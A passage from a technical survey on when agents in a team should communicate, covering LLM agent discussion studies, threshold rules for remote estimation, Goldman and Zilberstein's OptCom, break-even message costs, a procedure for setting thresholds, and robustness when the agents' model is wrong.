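Here γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement leads agents to the right answer, and a is the rate at which agents that go along with the majority also adopt its view in private. If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.2, a team can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than 60% of the time. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less and increased the benefit of discussion. But forcing agents to state their private answers improved only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the others were already stating theirs.

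The content of messages matters too. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a practical version of the two-light problem. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%, so they would learn nothing by exchanging these estimates. In a test with more product details, teams that pooled probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while teams that exchanged the facts got all 60, with both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

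A short question can also make the reply more useful. In another of their tests, one agent had a table of error codes and the other needed a single entry. With a limit of 64 tokens, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent first said which code it needed, but only 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing which one was needed. The advantage disappeared when a more compact format let the whole table fit within the limit.

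### Selective and constant communication

In the tests with divided information, talking less was not always better. In Park and colleagues' finance problems, teams of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B agents did better when everyone spoke in turn than when a coordinator chose whom to ask. The difference was 17.8 points when each member had one key fact, and 31.4 points when one member had all but one of the key facts. The coordinator's questions were often too narrow, so members reported only some of what they knew.

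In a set of tax problems, however, some messages badly hurt performance. Members without any key facts had received long source documents and sent messages based on them. When the researchers removed these messages and changed nothing else, the success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9% for Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GPT-5.5 combined. The researchers knew which members had the key facts, whereas a real agent would have to judge whether it had anything useful to say.

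The largest reported gain from controlling communication is in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). Its controller monitors a team's uncertainty, disagreement and repetition, then decides what kind of message to request and from whom. On HiddenBench, the controller's best version averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in turn. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, it solved every problem. The comparison may not be exact, because the controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests it was tested on only 45 of the 65 problems.

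This controller is also not a decentralised trigger, because it reads every agent's beliefs after each message, and an agent deciding for itself would not know its teammates' beliefs. The controller can also try out several possible messages before adding one to the discussion, and the trial messages use tokens even if they are never added.

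## Setting the threshold and testing the trigger

After choosing a trigger, a designer still has to set its threshold and test whether the trigger helps. Researchers have fully solved the threshold problem in theory for remote estimation, which is much simpler than a Dec-POMDP.

A sensor watches a quantity that drifts at random, such as a household's energy use, and an estimator somewhere else has to keep track of it. At each step the sensor either reports the current value, at a fixed cost, or stays silent. The quantity X changes according to

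X(t+1) = a × X(t) + W(t)

where a is a constant and W is random noise. The aim is to minimise the average estimation error plus the cost of the reports.

### When a threshold is provably best

Imer and Başar (2005) studied a sensor that could send only a limited number of reports. They assumed it would use thresholds and worked out the best ones. Lipsa and Martins (2011), in *Remote State Estimation With Communication Costs for First-Order LTI Systems*, dropped that assumption and proved that no other kind of rule does better than thresholds when the noise is Gaussian. Nayyar, Başar and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Strategies for Communication and Remote Estimation with an Energy Harvesting Sensor*, reached a similar result for a sensor that runs on energy from its surroundings, such as sunlight.

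The best rule for the sensor is to report when

|X(t) − a × (last estimate)| ≥ k

If a report arrives, the estimator uses it. Otherwise it multiplies its last estimate by a.

The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric with a single peak, that the penalty for an error is the same in both directions and never falls as the error grows, and that every report arrives intact. When no report arrives, the estimator can infer that the error is between −k and k. Under these conditions the middle of that range is still the best guess, so the estimator loses nothing by ignoring what silence implies. Each report also resets the error to zero, so the sensor has to track only one number.

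Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *On the optimal thresholds in remote state estimation with communication costs*, looked for the range of message costs at which a given threshold is best, rather than the best threshold at a given cost. In one example, the quantity moves up by one with probability 0.3, down by one with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays the same. The penalty is the size of the error. The next table applies the long-run formulas from Chakravorty and Mahajan (2015), *Fundamental limits of remote estimation of autoregressive Markov processes under communication constraints*, to this example.

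| Threshold k | Reports per step | Average error | Best when a report costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | up to 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 1.11 to 4.67 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 4.67 to 12.4 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 1.25 | 12.4 to 25.9 |

Each boundary in the last column is the extra error divided by the number of reports saved. Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 adds 0.5 to the average error and saves 0.45 reports per step, so the boundary is 0.5 / 0.45 ≈ 1.11. At that cost per report, the two thresholds do equally well.

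### Where the proof stops applying

*Structure of optimal strategies for remote estimation over Gilbert-Elliott channel with feedback* (2017) extends the result to a channel that loses messages in bursts, as long as the noise is still symmetric with a single peak.

Other changes alter the rule. In *Optimal Communication Scheduling and Remote Estimation over an Additive Noise Channel* (2016), the channel distorts each report. The sensor should withhold some values even if it may transmit at every step, because knowing that a value lies in a certain range can be more useful to the estimator than a distorted reading. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) considers a channel whose reliability depends on how much the sensor has used it. The best rule may then tolerate a larger error in one direction than in the other, even though the noise and the penalty are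 symmetric. The same can happen when two sensors share a channel and their messages can collide.

General teams break the assumptions more seriously. Each agent both sends and receives, its actions change what the others will see, and, as the earlier tiger examples showed, the harm from silence does not grow steadily with the distance between beliefs. No theorem therefore supports a threshold on that distance. A threshold on the value of a message is safe in principle, since a team should always send a message that is worth more than it costs. But the value has to include all the message's consequences, including its effect on later messages, and it can be calculated exactly only in small or specially structured problems.

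### Computing the best time to communicate

Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Goal-oriented Dec-MDPs with Direct Communication*, tried to calculate that value exactly for one structured class of problems. Two robots have to meet on a grid, and each move succeeds with probability P. Whenever they communicate, they learn each other's position and head for the midpoint between them. The designer fixes this behaviour in advance, so only the timing of messages is left to decide.

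A simple greedy method assumes that the robots will communicate only once more and picks the best time to do so. With P = 0.4 and the robots five cells apart, they should communicate at step 4 if the message cost is 1 and at step 9 if it is 10. If they are 12 cells apart and the message cost is 10, they should wait until step 16.

Goldman and Zilberstein's second method, OptCom, accounts for further exchanges by working backwards. It starts with the pairs of positions closest to the goal and, for each pair, with the last time step. For every position a robot might have reached since the last exchange, it compares the value of communicating with the value of staying silent for another step and keeps the better option. It reuses values from earlier calculations, so its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

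They state that OptCom finds the best timing if the robots' moves and observations do not affect each other, messages always arrive, and the robots never get further from the goal. They tested it with a message cost of 0.1 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The reported scores equal −2 per step, which is what the two robots lose by moving, so they leave out the message cost. The last two columns deduct it.

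| P | Silence | Greedy (messages) | OptCom (messages) | Greedy after message costs | OptCom after message costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −71.1 | −62.8 (20.8) | −63.2 (30.6) | −64.9 | −66.3 |
| 0.4 | −42.1 | −37.8 (12.2) | −37.7 (17.9) | −39.0 | −39.5 |
| 0.6 | −29.1 | −26.8 (8.3) | −26.6 (12.3) | −27.6 | −27.9 |
| 0.8 | −22.3 | −20.7 (4.6) | −20.6 (9.3) | −21.2 | −21.5 |

OptCom's robots communicated at every step but one, and the greedy method did better in every row after subtracting message costs. An optimal rule could not do consistently worse than a simpler one. One likely reason is that OptCom's formula for silence omits the chance that the other robot will start an exchange, so it undervalues silence. The proof also assumes that the robots are closer together at each exchange than at the previous one, but sometimes neither has moved.

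When agents interfere with each other, Goldman and Zilberstein can only bound the loss. In their later article, they consider a related method that also chooses each agent's local goals. If one agent's choice of goal can raise the other's costs by at most Δ, the method loses at most 2TΔ over T steps. With ten steps and Δ = 0.5, the bound is 10 points, which may be more than well-timed communication could gain.

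### Break-even prices for whole teams

Without a proof, a designer has to compare triggers by experiment. The break-even price carries over directly from the sensor problem:

break-even price = (extra reward) / (extra messages)

In Roth's two-agent tiger problem, full communication earned 1.83 more points than the trigger but used 8.23 more messages, which gives the break-even message cost of 0.22 points mentioned earlier. The trigger used 1.77 messages and earned 14.68 more points than constant listening without communication, so it is better than silence up to a message cost of about 8.3 points. The trigger is therefore the best of the three when the message cost is between these two figures. Both are approximate because Roth discounted later rewards but counted all messages equally.

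For box pushing over 100 steps, full communication earned 438.6 points more than MAOP-COMM and communicated in 87.7 more steps. Full communication therefore does better unless each step with communication costs more than about 5 points. MAOP-COMM does better than no communication until that cost reaches about 37 points.

These costs can change which trigger performs better. Over 20 steps of box pushing, Dec-Comm earned more than MAOP-COMM before communication costs. The next table subtracts those costs from the rewards that Wu and colleagues reported.

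| Cost of a step with communication | Silence | MAOP-COMM | Dec-Comm with particles | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 99.3 | 136.8 | 222.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 103.4 | 182.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 76.3 | −30.3 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | −15.7 | −698.3 | −777.5 |

Dec-Comm is not the best choice in any row, or at any communication cost between the rows. When that cost is low enough for Dec-Comm to beat MAOP-COMM, full communication beats both.

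The number of messages means little without the reward. A silent team always sends the fewest, and in some tasks it earns nearly as much reward as any other team. In the broadcast problem, Wu and colleagues' silent team earned 89.95 over 100 steps, and full communication earned 90.6. MAOP-COMM and Dec-Comm sent no messages in this problem, but that does not show that their triggers work well, because the team only needs to give priority to the agent whose queue fills faster.

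### A procedure for choosing the threshold

The same calculation gives a practical way to set a threshold in a simulator:

1. Express the message cost C in units of reward. If a message takes a turn, C is what the team would have earned in that turn.
2. Estimate the loss L from an error, by running the simulator from the same states with the right joint action and with a typical wrong one. For a trigger based on confidence, start at 1 − C/L.
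3. Run a silent team and a team with full communication. If their rewards are almost equal, no trigger can gain much.
4. Sweep the threshold from a value at which the trigger never fires to one at which it always does. Use the same starting conditions for every setting.
5. Plot the average reward, before message costs, against the average number of messages. Discard any setting that is not the best at any price, as with Dec-Comm above.
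6. Start with the remaining setting that sends the fewest messages. Move to the next one as long as the break-even price between the two is higher than C.

In the sensor example, a designer facing a report cost of 6 would lower k from 4 to 3, because the break-even price for that step is 12.4, which is above 6. The designer would stop at k = 3, because the break-even price for the next step is 4.67, which is below 6.

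Triggers that already subtract the message cost, such as Roth's, need the sweep too, and the designer can run it by varying the cost that the agents assume. Since Roth's agents overvalue silence, they might do better if they assumed a cost somewhat below the real one.

The sweep takes many runs because rewards often vary far more within a setting than between settings. Even with Roth's 20,000 trials of the tiger problem, the break-even message cost of 0.22 has a 95% range of about 0.16 to 0.28, based on the reported spreads. With 100 trials, the standard error of the difference in reward would have been 3.4 points, nearly twice the difference.

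### Baselines for a fair test

A trigger determines both how often a team communicates and when. To separate these effects, a test needs to compare the triggered team with teams that send the same number of messages but don't use the agents' observations to time them.

The sensor problem shows how much timing can matter. With k = 3, the sensor in the earlier example reports every 15 steps on average. This table uses the squared error because Chakravorty and Mahajan's formulas for other schedules do.

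| Schedule, one report per 15 steps on average | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.33 |
| Fixed interval | 4.2 |
| Random | 8.4 |

Reporting at random times does twice as badly as reporting at a fixed interval because it leaves some very long gaps, during which the error builds up. A trigger that beats random timing may therefore only be spacing its messages more evenly. It also has to beat the best fixed interval before we can conclude that it responds to what the agents have seen.

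Silence and full communication are the two ends of the scale for judging a trigger. The silent team should follow a plan made for silence. If it instead follows Roth's plan, which assumes free communication, it never opens a door, and the comparison makes communication look more valuable than it is.

The score for full communication should include the cost of its messages. Goldman and Zilberstein included it in a simulated factory where one machine makes cereal boxes, the other fills bags, and each product needs a matching box and bag. At a message cost of 0.1, communicating at every step did better than planned communication in two of three cases. At a cost of 1, planned communication did better in all three, scoring −19.6 against −27.0 where its lead was largest.

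All the teams should also choose their actions in the same way, which they did not in Wu and colleagues' comparison of MAOP-COMM with Dec-Comm. If researchers tune a trigger's settings, they should put the same effort into tuning the baselines. Goldman and Zilberstein also tested robots that communicated when they reached a sub-goal, and reported results for the best of several sub-goal sizes. At some of the other sizes, the robots did worse than if they had never communicated.

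### Signs of a faulty trigger

A sweep can also reveal faults that a single average would hide.

| Sign | Likely cause | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after costs rises as messages get dearer | Agents pay for a gain that a teammate's message would have brought anyway | The rovers' jump from about 7 to 9.5 at a message cost of 5 |
| The trigger never fires | The threshold lies outside the range the test can reach | MAOP-COMM's test at ε = 0.01 in the tiger problem |
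| The trigger always fires | Nothing gives the agents a reason to stay silent | IC3Net's gate in cooperative tasks |
| Agents nearly always agree but earn little | They agree on actions that their pooled observations would rule out | VerifyAC when both agents hear "right" |

The simulator has access to every agent's observations, so the designer can look for the cause directly. At each step, the simulator can compute the best joint action given the pooled observations and compare it with what the team would do without communicating. The trigger is missing useful messages if the two actions often differ at steps where nobody communicates, and it is sending unnecessary messages if they are usually the same at steps where somebody does.

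### When the agents' model is wrong

A simulator normally uses the same probabilities as the agents, so these tests cannot show what happens when the agents' model is wrong. Suppose two agents in the tiger problem believe they hear correctly with probability 0.7, but the true figure is 0.6. After both hear "left", they assign probability 0.845 to the tiger being on the left and expect 9.1 points from opening the right-hand door. The true probability is 0.692, and the true expected reward is −1.5 points.

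The agents share the same error, so they still choose the same action and would pass a check for action consistency. Communicating more would not correct the model, because the agents would still interpret their pooled observations with the wrong probabilities. The damage could be worse if the agents' models differed, because their lists of possible joint beliefs would no longer match and the guarantees that depend on identical lists would fail.

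Kwak, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Teamwork and Coordination Under Model Uncertainty in DEC-POMDPs*, designed an algorithm for such conditions, called Selective-Team-Comm (STC). Like Roth's agents, STC's agents start from a plan that assumes free communication. But they consider sending a message only at a "trigger point", a step at which one of these conditions holds:

- The agent's own action in the plan depends on what its teammates have observed, so it may need to ask.
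- A teammate's action depends on what the agent has observed, so it may need to tell.

At a trigger point, the agent estimates the team's reward with and without an exchange, and communicates if the exchange would raise the reward by more than the message cost. To estimate the reward without an exchange, it assumes its teammates will act on the most likely joint belief and picks its own best response. At all other steps, it follows the plan without further calculation.

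Kwak and colleagues compared STC with Roth's algorithm and MAOP-COMM on two small problems, each three steps long. In one, two agents on a 2-by-3 grid earned 10 points by meeting in the same cell and performing a task together. The team lost 5 points if an agent tried the task alone. The other was the tiger problem. The researchers added random errors to the transition and observation probabilities without telling the planner or the agents. A parameter α set the size of the errors, from 10 (large) to 10,000 (small). If α is the total weight of the error distribution, a probability that the agents believe to be 0.7 would typically be wrong by about 14 percentage points when α is 10 and by half a point when α is 10,000. The message cost was 5%, 20% or 50% of the plan's expected value.

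Over 600 trials per setting, STC earned much more reward than the other two algorithms on the grid, and slightly less than Roth's in the tiger problem. At the highest message cost, STC's average reward was still positive, while the other two had fallen below zero. Rising costs hurt MAOP-COMM's reward most because its trigger doesn't take them into account.

These results do not show that STC handles a wrong model better. If it did, its lead should grow as the errors get larger, but Kwak and colleagues discuss only the size of the lead. The results may instead reflect a difference between the two problems. On the grid, agents mostly move independently, and STC lets them act on their own observations without a message. In the tiger problem, every action needs coordination, which favours Roth's stricter rule.

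STC handled a larger problem than its rivals could. The problem was a 288-state grid with extra tasks that one agent could do alone. MAOP-COMM did not finish a trial within the 30-minute limit, and Roth's algorithm took more than an hour even with a single particle. STC took less than 250 seconds when the message cost was low, keeping only the most likely joint beliefs. When a message cost as much as the whole plan was worth, the agents stayed silent longer and had more possible beliefs to track, and STC exceeded the time limit if it kept more than five.

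A designer can test any trigger for this weakness by changing the probabilities that the agents use, leaving the simulator as it is, and repeating the sweep. In the tiger problem, the agents would assume a hearing accuracy of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 while the true accuracy stayed at 0.7. If the best threshold differs greatly between the three cases, a threshold that does reasonably well in all of them is a safer choice than the one that does best when the model is exactly right.
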